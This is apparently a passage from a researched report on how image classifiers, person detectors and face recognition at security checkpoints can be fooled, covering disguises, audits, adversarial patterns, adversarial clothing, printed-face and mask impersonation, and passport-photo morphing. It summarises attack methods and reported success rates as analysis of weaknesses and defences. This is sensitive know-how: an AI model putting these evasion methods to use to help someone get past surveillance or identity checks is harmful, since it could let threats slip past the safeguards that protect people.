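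The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues consider groups whose deserving members get lower scores, and groups for whom any change is harder. Both bear more of the burden, and the difference grows as the institution raises its threshold. In the American credit scores they studied, creditworthy black borrowers got lower scores. At a checkpoint, the disadvantaged groups might be labourers who carry long tools, or displaced people who own only one set of clothes. Some civilians could not adapt at all. A borrower can open another credit line, but a man of fighting age cannot become older, so a stricter classifier that relied on age would produce more false alarms against men like him.

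An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one subgroup. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a bound for subgroups from the same mathematics as Le Cam's lemma. Under this bound, if the 90 medics are at a distance of 0.05 from the disguised fighters, catching 80% of those fighters means stopping at least 67 or 68 medics. That is three-quarters of the medics but only 7.5% of all 900 civilians. If the operators promised to stop no more than 2% of medics, the classifier could catch at most 7% of the disguised fighters.

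Garland writes about software that detects AI-written student essays, where the pattern has appeared in practice. He cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged these essays because they happened to resemble AI writing, although the students were not imitating anyone.

Instead of distrusting the cue, the designer may be able to audit it, that is, check whether it is genuine. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, observe that a designer whose only tool is the classifier must give less weight to a useful cue that is easy to fake, or drop it, and honest people then lose the benefit of it. They add audits as a second tool. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2,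 and being caught instead of accepted costs 2. The two options have the same expected cost when the lender detects 20% of fakes. If it detects only 5%, inventing assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, and the applicant cheats. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential.

At the checkpoint, the equivalent might be to search one in five people in coats at random, which would affect about 18 medics instead of 90. Whether this would deter fighters depends on what they have to lose. Someone who expects to die in an attack may fear no penalty except losing the chance to get through. If the coat costs a tenth of what getting through is worth to them, the searches would have to catch 90% of disguised fighters before the attempt stopped being worthwhile, and most medics would be searched again.

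Audits also lead to false accusations against honest people, so more auditing is not always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best amount of auditing is the least that deters cheating. They find that an institution prefers rare checks with harsh penalties if it does not bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild penalties.

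### Whether imperfect disguises leave usable traces

Defenders of image classifiers can fairly point out that real disguises are seldom perfect. Coats fit badly, rifles make bulges, and some fighters don't bother with a disguise. Suppose a bulge is visible under the coats of 30% of the disguised fighters, and of 3% of the medics because they carry equipment. The guard then sees bulges on about 18 fighters and 3 medics, and searching them is clearly useful. But the other 42 disguised fighters have no visible bulge, so the search misses them.

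Chakraborty and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. If two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples from the same source will show which distribution they came from. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance, so halving the distance requires four times as many samples. Their example is a social media account, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts.

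A checkpoint camera gets many frames of each person, but the frames are far from independent. If the coat hides the rifle in one frame, it probably hides it in the next twenty. Seeing the same person on different days would help more. Pictures of many different people are closer to independent, but they are evidence about the group. A rise from 90 coats a month to 150 is good evidence that some of the wearers are not medics, but it doesn't show which ones.

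The optimistic argument also depends on the difference existing. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) argues that AI-generated content can always be detected, assuming that the distributions of real and generated content differ by more than some positive amount (the Likelihood-Gap Hypothesis). The flaws in generated images are not deliberate, but a fighter who knows about the bulge can shrink the difference by carrying a smaller weapon.

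A classifier can use even a clear trace of a disguise, such as a bulge, only if it has learned to recognize it, and a network trained without disguised fighters is unlikely to learn this. Developers could add staged disguises to the training set, but the network would then learn the traces left by actors, which may differ from those left by real fighters.

The money or effort needed to remove a trace can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models two rounds of decisions, in which the first round changes how much money or effort people need to game the second, by an amount the designer cannot know in advance. For example, fighters who bought coats for one checkpoint already have them for the next.

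## Patterns designed to force a wrong label

A medic's coat works as a disguise against a classifier because real medics wear one. An engineered pattern doesn't need any association with protected people, because its designer computes it from the network's calculations.

### Small changes that add up

Training adjusts a network's weights using a gradient, a list of how fast the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation works on pixels. Someone with a copy of the network can hold the weights fixed and work out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the probability of "protected". Changing all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this probability produces what researchers call an adversarial example.

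The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the sum is the logit for "protected" minus the logit for "threatening". A man with a rifle gets a sum of −4, which the sigmoid function turns into a 1.8% probability of being protected. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average absolute value of 0.1. If the adversary changes every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by

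10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

The sum is now 6, and the probability of "protected" is 99.8%. Each pixel has changed by only 1% of the range from black to white, so a person comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, random changes of 0.01 mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.1, enough to raise the probability from 1.8% to 2.0%. A classifier that handles grainy pictures well can therefore still fail on a computed pattern.

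In a neural network the gradient itself changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the standard objective as

maximise log P(target label | altered image), with the distance between the altered and original images below ε

Here ε limits how much the image may change, and every pixel must stay between black and white. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label. When a classifier has a thousand labels, this is harder than causing an arbitrary mistake, but with two labels there is no difference, because the only wrong label for a threatening person is "protected". The same objective can also produce a pattern that imitates a particular face, and a variant changes the classifier's confidence but not its label.

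### What a printed pattern has to survive

At the checkpoint the adversary cannot edit the image file, so the pattern has to work on cloth or paper in front of a camera. Early patterns often didn't. In *physical objects that fool neural nets*, labsix, the group behind the work just described, describes an altered photograph of a tabby cat that the classifier recognised as a cat again after a slight rotation.

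Distance is a problem because neighbouring parts of the pattern merge into one pixel. If one spot is meant to be 0.01 brighter and the next 0.01 darker, the merged pixel doesn't change. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this loss by building patterns from larger areas of uniform colour. A side view makes the pattern look narrower, folds hide parts of it, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of 30 kinds of printed patch at five light levels, in which the patches became less effective as the light grew brighter.

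Athalye and colleagues dealt with these variations by including them in the objective. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, maximises

average over *t* of [ log P(target label | *t*(altered image)) − λ × visible change under *t* ]

where *t* is one way the camera might see the object, such as turned by 20 degrees in dim light, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises visible changes. At each step, the software draws new random views and improves the pattern for all of them together. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% from the front and 5% from the side, while another gives it 80% from both. The average logarithm is about −1.5 for the first and −0.2 for the second, so the method prefers the second. It gives up some strength in the best view to avoid failing in the worst.

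A pattern that must work over a wider range of views generally has to be more visible, and it may still fail outside the range the designer chose. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), a study of camouflage-like clothing, illustrates how much the choice of range matters. When the designers simulated how the fabric would deform, the clothes fooled a detector 86% of the time. Without that simulation they fooled it 19% of the time, and random camouflage never did.

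### The turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle

Athalye and colleagues tested their method on Inception-v3, a Google classifier with a thousand everyday labels. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface colours optimised for randomly chosen target labels. They optimised the colours under simulated changes in distance, rotation, background, lighting and camera noise, and allowed for errors in the printer's colours. They took 100 photographs of each printed object from different viewpoints.

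| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not give the altered turtle the target label, it often gave it a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster".

The experiment used Inception-v3, which is long out of date, but it countered the argument that real systems were safe because cameras move. It caused the equivalent of a false alarm by getting a harmless plastic turtle labelled as a weapon. An armed intruder would want the opposite error, a threat labelled as harmless, and would have to cause it with clothes, which bend and crease in ways a plastic turtle does not.

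*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker based on the same averaging. When the sticker lay on a table next to a banana, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was in full view, but the sticker had more influence on the classifier, much as the handwritten word "iPod" had more influence than the apple.

### Missing a person and mislabelling one

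A pattern can hide its wearer from the detector, or it can leave the detection box in place and change the classifier's label. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which studies patterns that an attacker can switch between effects, treats these as separate goals, along with making a nonexistent object appear and making an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is.

Most clothing studies pursue only the first goal. Their "attack success rate" is the share of people the detector fails to find, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier would call those people protected. *InvisibiliTee* (2022) sorts 15 successful digital attacks with a T-shirt pattern by type. In 12, the detector found nobody, in two it drew a misleading or incomplete box, and in one it labelled the wearer "cake". The designers had not aimed for that label, and a wearer could not rely on getting it again.

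There is much less evidence about forcing a model to give a person a chosen label. *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) describes an attack on a model that lists a pedestrian's age, sex, clothing and bags. In one physical demonstration, the model reported that a man was carrying nothing, although the correct entry was "other". In a second picture, it reported a backpack. The first error is close to what an armed intruder would want, but two photographs cannot establish a success rate. The model also wrongly listed jeans and trainers for the man when there was no attack.

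The closest published case to a false "protected" label involves ships. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) mentions earlier work in which patches led an image classifier to label a military vessel as civilian. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik describes how patches on uniforms could cause an autonomous system to classify soldiers as civilians, but reports no test of this. Kwik also raises the opposite danger, that an armed group could make handbags register as rifles near a busy market to draw fire away from its own soldiers.

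The uniform patches are probably possible, because the designer only has to put a different label into the objective. Bagley and colleagues describe detectors as harder to fool than classifiers. This is probably because a detector considers many overlapping boxes, and the patch fails if even one of them still reveals the person, while a classifier gives a single answer. But this argument relies on related results, and the success rates below are not a substitute for a measured rate of missed threats.

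### Clothing against person detectors

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) describes an early garment that worked on moving people. When the researchers changed the wearer and the location, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 48% of cases and another detector did in 59%. The success rate was about 10 percentage points lower in physical tests than in digital ones. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues reached a 96% success rate in physical tests against Faster R-CNN, which was an old design by then.

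Some surveillance systems also use thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation from warm bodies. A printed colour pattern usually does not show up in a thermal picture, so a thermal camera might still detect a person wearing one. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothes patterned for both kinds of camera. They tested three detectors that combine the two pictures at an early, middle or late stage of processing, and a pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for each picture. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, filmed indoors and outdoors from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

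Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, put heat-insulating material inside a coat that looks ordinary to the eye. They filmed eight volunteers and tested the detector YOLOv9. The table gives the percentage of people missed in each study.

| Detector | Patterned clothes, simulated | Patterned clothes, filmed | Ordinary clothes, filmed |
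|---|---|---|---|
| Both pictures, combined early | 100.0% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Both pictures, combined midway | 100.0% | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Both pictures, combined late | 99.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| YOLOv11, visible light | 98.8% | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 99.4% | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| YOLOv9, thermal, indoors | 86.4% | 80.1% | 7.1% |
| YOLOv9, thermal, outdoors | 86.4% | 76.9% | 8.4% |

For the clothes aimed at both cameras, average success fell from 99.6% in simulation to 71.0% on film. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes about 14% of the time, so the pattern added about 57 percentage points to the miss rate. The thermal coat's success rate fell less, but it started from a lower rate in simulation.

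The figures also depend on the detector score below which the researchers counted a person as missed, which was 0.6 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. Operators who set a lower threshold would detect more of the wearers but would also get more false detections.

The thermal coat's effect depends on the wearer's pose. The detector missed 81% of people when they stood with their arms hanging down, but only 61% when they crossed their arms over the pattern. The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, while fog made little difference. In weather above about 30°C, the insulating material can reach nearly the same temperature as the body, and the pattern fades.

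Flat patches that people hold or wear have had more mixed results. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a moving car as it approached a person holding a printed patch. Within 4 metres, a small detector missed the person for more than two seconds straight, though it had detected the same person holding blank paper with over 90% confidence. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also report high success in physical tests, but they measured it only within 30 degrees of the front and at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which is closer than a security camera would usually be.

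In a more controlled test, Bagley and colleagues attached a screen to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that they could show different patterns in exactly the same position, and filmed from 2 to 9 metres. The patterns generally became less effective with distance, but with large, unexplained jumps. On real people, they failed in most of the positions and rotations the researchers tried. Bagley's group is independent of the teams behind the 2025 and 2026 garments, but those teams share several members with each other, so the high success rates for clothing still need independent confirmation.

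Digital tests can also be a poor guide to which pattern will work best in the physical world. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patterns placed around a vehicle worked best in digital tests, but patterns on the vehicle itself generally worked better when photographed from the air.

### An adversary who cannot query the system

For most of these results, the designers had a copy of the network they were attacking. An adversary outside a checkpoint usually has to design a pattern against public models and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model they have never used.

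Patterns designed to fool a single model transfer unpredictably to others. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations of clothing for both cameras, three patterns, each designed for just one of the three combined detectors, fooled YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time, hardly more often than plain clothes did. The same patterns fooled another unseen detector, Deformable DETR, between 49% and 92% of the time. An adversary who could not test the pattern could not know which result to expect.

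A pattern designed against several models at once is more likely to fool other models, because it has to exploit features that the models share. In the same simulations, a pattern designed this way fooled four unseen detectors between 76% and 99% of the time. Yan and colleagues found that even patches designed against a single model transferred broadly. They designed patches against each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight, scoring how well each detector still found people relative to its performance on pictures without a patch (100%). Every combination scored below 45%.

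Transfer between models is weaker in the physical world. In the thermal study, Zhu and colleagues filmed coats designed for YOLOv9 alone and coats designed for three models together, then tested the images on detectors they had not used in the design. DINO missed 19% of people in the first kind of coat and 57% in the second, while YOLOv8 missed 50% and 68%. Randomly placed insulation had already caused YOLOv9 to miss 23% to 27% of people, so the optimisation may have contributed little to the 19% on DINO. Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches on unseen models in the physical world, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other researchers leave out similar failures, the published figures make transfer look more reliable than it is.

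All of these detectors look for people, and developers train them on broadly similar public pictures. A classifier that separates protected from threatening people might be trained on secret images labeled according to one army's rules. To build a substitute, the adversary would have to guess those rules and collect pictures, which makes the attack less likely to transfer. But Kwik notes that military developers are short of data and that developers often adapt an existing model instead of starting from scratch. If that model is public, the adversary can start from it too, and many of its features will probably remain in the adapted version.

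Even a pattern that transfers has to keep working while its wearer walks past. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that surveillance software usually tracks people over time, so missing someone in one frame may not matter if it finds them again in the next. Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 71% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.71^10, or about 3%. Successive frames are similar, so the real chance is higher, but a success rate averaged over separate frames does not show how much higher.

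An adversary without access to the system therefore has some chance of fooling it with an engineered pattern but little idea how large that chance is, which is another reason to prefer a medic's coat. Engineered patterns are a more serious threat where the operators use a public model unchanged or where someone has leaked the model. Developers can train a network on such patterns in advance to make it more resistant to them, a defence called adversarial training.

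### People can often guess the wrong label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether networks see images as differently from people as adversarial examples suggest. In eight online experiments, most with about 200 people each, they asked people to guess which label a machine had given to images designed to fool it. In the first, people saw 48 meaningless patterns, each with the machine's label and a random alternative. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

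One experiment used computer renderings of 106 objects that Athalye and colleagues had designed, such as an orange that a classifier labeled a power drill. Participants saw each object from three sides. Of the participants, 83% chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict, and for 78% of the objects, participants as a group did so. These percentages include results above chance by any margin, so they do not measure how often people chose the classifier's label.

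The participants chose from a short list of labels, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that many would have thought of "power drill" unprompted. They also doubt that anyone could decipher changes as faint as those in the linear example. But rotation and distance destroy faint patterns most easily. The researchers conjecture that a pattern will tend to look like its target to humans if it is visible, survives changes of view and transfers between models, and if the model under attack recognises ordinary images as well as people do. They note that the toaster sticker looks quite like a toaster.

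If the conjecture holds for people at a checkpoint, a robust pattern for "protected" might contain something like a white coat or a red cross, and the difference between an engineered pattern and mimicry would shrink. A guard might then notice an odd patch of white and red on a man's jacket. The thermal coat would still look ordinary to a guard, because its pattern shows up only on a thermal camera.

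## Mistaken identity in face recognition

Some checkpoints compare faces with photographs on file rather than checking for coats and rifles. The file may be a watch list of threatening people or a register of authorised visitors. A false match between a passer-by and someone on the watch list raises a false alarm, but a false match between an intruder and an authorised visitor opens the barrier to a threat. If the software fails to find a true match, a fighter on the watch list gets through, while an authorised visitor only has to wait for a guard.

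### From a photograph to a similarity score

A detector finds the face in the picture. The software then rotates and scales the picture to put the eyes and mouth in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the face. During training, developers adjust the network so that photographs of the same person get similar embeddings and those of different people get dissimilar ones. The network can then compare people who were not in the training pictures, so operators can add someone to a list with a single photograph.

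A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. An authorised visitor's photograph on file has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and today's picture of her has (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. An intruder's face has (0.8, −0.6), and its similarity to her photograph is 0.48 − 0.48, or 0. If the operators set the threshold at 0.5, the software accepts her and rejects him. A lower threshold would produce more false matches, and a higher one would reject more genuine visitors.

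When a visitor shows a pass, the software checks only the claimed identity, by comparing the live face with the photograph of the pass's owner. Without a pass, or when checking against a watch list, it has to search the whole gallery (all the photographs on file).

### How false matches add up in a search

A search gives a false match many chances to happen. Let *f* be the probability that one comparison of two different people produces a score above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of people in the gallery. If the person at the barrier is not among them and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

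1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The table uses a false match rate of one in a million per comparison and an assumed 10,000 passers-by a day who are not in the gallery.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match per search | People falsely matched per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 952 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,321 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | almost all 10,000 |

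The first row is an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), in which a casino looks for 500 known cheats among its visitors. Its staff would have to investigate five innocent people every day.

Operators of large galleries therefore raise the threshold. To keep the casino's rate of one false match in 2,000 searches with a million people on file, they would need a false match rate of one in two billion per comparison. At that threshold the software would also miss more true matches. The formula does not apply to every product, because some developers adjust each score to the rest of the gallery, or search without comparing the photo with everyone on file. NIST has found that with some of these algorithms the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

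### Why a score is not a probability of identity

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100, or 300 to 10,000. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

| Algorithm | Score | False match rate at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6,803.72 | below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
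| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2,521 | about 1 in 2 | Failed match |

A guard who read the scores as probabilities would trust NEC's old algorithm, at 56%, more than Paravision's new one, at 41%, although Paravision's result is far stronger evidence.

The false match rate measures how often two different people score this high. The guard needs to know how likely it is that the software has the wrong person, which also depends on how many people on the list actually turn up. Suppose that one of the casino's 10,000 daily visitors is a known cheat and that the software has a 99% chance of recognising him. On an average day it raises five false alarms and about one correct one, so about one alert in six is right. A guard who took "one in a million" to mean that each alert was 99.9999% certain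 would be wrong about most of the people the casino stopped.

On a day when none of the cheats comes, every alert is wrong. Watch lists are usually in a similar situation, because almost nobody who walks past a camera in a stadium or station is on the list.

### Mistakes without any disguise

Leading algorithms are now very accurate on good pictures. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024, NEC's best algorithm in NIST's search test missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in NIST's latest searches of police photographs, including one of 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it using photographs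 taken up to 17 years later, and even using one taken in full profile.

Grother says a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the photograph on file is not too old, and the picture is well taken and has not been manipulated. An adversary can break some of these conditions, and others can fail without any interference.

Ageing matters most for people photographed as children. When NIST searched a gallery of 1.6 million for people enrolled ten years earlier, in their early teens, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys. It did best with people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Injuries and poor pictures also cause misses.

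According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches happen mainly because two faces are alike, and they happen even in pristine photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case, and by Grother's figures about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. Very small pictures can also produce false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a face of 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a different person, and a face far from a security camera can easily be that small.

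False matches are also much more common in some groups than in others. NIST tested an algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. When comparing people within the same group, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. By the formula above, searching for a person among 500 people from the same group would give a false match 3% of the time for the men and 99.9% of the time for the women.

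In searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people, another algorithm falsely matched 1 in 16 East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 East European men. The women's rate was about 80 times the men's, but the gallery held more than five times as many East Asian women as East European men, which gave the software more chances to match the women falsely. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 15. The difference depends heavily on the algorithm. With one, no group had more than three times the false match rate of East European women. In 2019, NIST found that the algorithms with the most even error rates were also among the most accurate.

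False matches between people from different regions were typically 10 to 100 times rarer than false matches within a group. A watch list made up mainly of young men from one region will therefore produce false alarms mainly against other young men from that region. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest rate of false matches.

### Two arrests

Police investigators often use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, eight for example, however low the scores are. The suspect's photograph will probably be among them if it is in the gallery, but if it isn't, the software still returns eight faces, all of innocent people. Only the investigators can then rule them out, and people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions.

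Grother cites two wrongful arrests, of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search with a blurred still from the shop's security camera had returned his old driving-licence photograph. Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019. The police had searched with the photograph on a false driving licence that a shoplifting suspect had handed over at a hotel. Parks showed that he had been about 30 miles away at the time. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

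Neither man was imitating anybody, and there is no sign that the real offenders were trying to look like them. Both searches are several years old, and current algorithms would probably do better with the same pictures. But even a better algorithm cannot find an offender who is not in the gallery, and it may return even closer lookalikes.

### Passing for a particular person

A designer can aim an engineered pattern at a person's embedding instead of a label, using much the same computation but maximising the similarity between the wearer's face and the target's. The printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016 aimed at a label, because the networks they tested had to choose someone from a fixed list. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) cites success rates of up to 97% for avoiding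 recognition and 75% for impersonation. Unlike the networks in the 2016 study, software with a similarity threshold can reject every candidate.

Claudel and colleagues trained a network to produce a patch for any wearer and target, and pasted the patches digitally onto photographs of celebrities. With the recognition model FaceNet, 27% of the altered faces scored above the threshold for the target, compared with 9% for the spectacle-frame method. The patches raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but the similarity to the wearer's own photographs was still 0.69.

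This difference matters if the system searches a gallery that contains both people, because the wearer's own photograph would usually rank first. It matters much less when someone shows a stolen pass, because the software then compares the live face only with the pass owner's. The study did not print patches, so its success rates are probably higher than a wearer would achieve in front of a camera.

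Avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation, because the disguise only has to produce an embedding far enough from the wearer's own. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted computer-generated stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. The paint worked well against convolutional networks, an older design, but had mixed results against transformers, a newer one. It was also less effective on real faces than in simulation. Avoiding recognition would be enough for someone on a watch list, though a guard would very likely notice the paint.

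An attacker can impersonate someone using a picture or mask of that person, which requires no computation. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several such methods. The results come from different systems and thresholds, so they give only a rough idea of which method works best.

| What the camera saw | How often the software accepted it as the target |
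|---|---|
| Printed photographs, or pictures on a screen | Over 90% in most earlier tests |
| Three-dimensional masks | Over 78% with most algorithms |
| Custom silicone masks, two commercial systems | 28% at worst |
| Faces printed on T-shirts, two systems | About 99% |

The systems accepted 28% of the silicone masks when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but rejected all of them when it allowed one in 10,000.

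Face recognition software can mistake a face printed on a T-shirt for the wearer's because it has no rule that a face must sit on a neck. Ibsen and colleagues tested 100 shirts printed with computer-generated faces, and three standard face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time. The impersonation succeeds if the software then uses the printed face instead of the wearer's. Printed faces had already appeared by accident in NIST's tests. In 2021, NIST removed pictures of T-shirts, tattoos and wall photographs from its test images because they contained the wrong faces.

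Ibsen and colleagues observe that the systems that recognised genuine users best also seemed the most vulnerable to copies. This makes sense because a sharp photograph of an authorised visitor shows her face, and accurate software will recognise it. The error lies in treating the match as proof that she is standing in front of the camera.

### One passport photograph for two people

A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces. In the example with two-number embeddings, the visitor's embedding was (0.6, 0.8) and the intruder's was (0.8, −0.6), and their similarity was 0. The point halfway between them, scaled to length 1, is about (0.99, 0.14), and its similarity to each of them is 0.71. A photograph with that embedding would match both people at a threshold of 0.5. Morphing software blends pictures, not embeddings, so a real morph's embedding will not lie exactly halfway, but it can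 match both people for the same reason.

The danger arises where people send in their own passport photographs. An accomplice with a clean record applies with a morph of both their own face and the threatening person's. The clerk sees a picture that resembles the applicant and issues a genuine passport, which the threatening person then uses to travel. At the border, the software compares the traveller one-to-one with the passport photograph and finds a match. A stricter check of the document would not expose the fraud, because the passport is genuine.

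Grother describes two chances to detect a morphed passport photograph. When the passport office receives the photograph, software can look for traces of blending, but this works mainly on morphs from programs it was trained on. At the border, software can compare the passport photograph with a live picture and look for signs of a second identity, which works better on morphs from unfamiliar programs. Officials can also prevent morphing by taking the photograph themselves.

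### Checking that a live person is present

A presentation attack uses a mask, print or screen to fool the camera. Presentation attack detection separately checks whether the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera. The software may look for the texture of paper or the interference patterns of a screen, measure depth, or prompt the person to turn their head.

The check can accept an attack as genuine or reject a genuine person as an attack. Testers measure the rates of these two errors separately, because a detector that rejected everybody would stop every attack. They sometimes summarise both rates in the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two are the same.

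Researchers tested five existing detectors on the T-shirts, and the best had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. If 10,000 genuine visitors and ten people in printed shirts came to the barrier, this detector would stop about 1,250 of the visitors and let one or two of the shirts through to the recognition software, which would accept nearly all such shirts. Ibsen and colleagues write that such a rate is typical for kinds of attack that were missing from a detector's training.

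They then tried a simpler check, in which one detector draws a box around the person, another draws a box around each face, and the software rejects any face that is too far below the top of the person. This separated all 1,608 pictures of printed shirts from all 152 genuine pictures. The test was easy, with one person at a time in front of a plain white wall. A mask would also pass the check, because it sits where a face should be. The check is still worth adding because an attacker would have to defeat it as well as any other defenses.

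Independent testing also suggests that no single detector is enough. In 2023 NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack, using ordinary pictures without depth sensors. Some caught two or three kinds reliably, but none caught them all. Those results are old, but the T-shirt figures are evidence that unfamiliar attacks were still a problem in 2026.

### Recognising people by their bodies

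When a face is hidden or too small, a surveillance system can try to recognise the whole body, which is called re-identification. The software computes an embedding from a picture of the person and looks for similar embeddings from other cameras, for example to follow an intruder from the gate to a car park.

Clothes cover most of the body and are easy to tell apart, so a network trained on one day's video can learn another shortcut, which is to match coats. If an intruder then takes off his coat, the system may lose him or treat him as a new arrival. It can also confuse two people in the same uniform. If an intruder puts on a jacket like an authorised visitor's, the system could mistake him for her as it follows her from camera to camera.

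Developers can train on pictures of the same people in different clothes, which forces the network to use build, posture and hair. These cues are weaker than clothing, and a distant camera records less of them. The standard collections are poor tests of this method because they mostly show each person in a single outfit. Market-1501, for example, has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people from six cameras.

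Claudel and colleagues used Market-1501 to test engineered patches. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when all the pictures of the right person come before everyone else's in the results. An engineered patch lowered it from 90% to 0.4%, while a random patch of the same kind lowered it only to 75%. On a second network that the patch designers had not used, it fell from 72% to 0.4%. Patches made to look natural lowered it only to 43% on that network. As with the faces, these patches existed only in the image files.

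### Adults who pass as children

Facial age checks estimate a person's age without identifying them. On a service reserved for children, the children are the protected people and an adult who wants to contact them is the threatening person, so the dangerous mistake is to label an adult as a child.

Most published results concern the opposite mistake. The "Challenge 25" test imitates a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification, and a false positive is an underage customer whom the software judges to be old enough. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported false positive rates between 4.7% and 35.3% for the first algorithms NIST tested, in May 2024. By May 2026 the best rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

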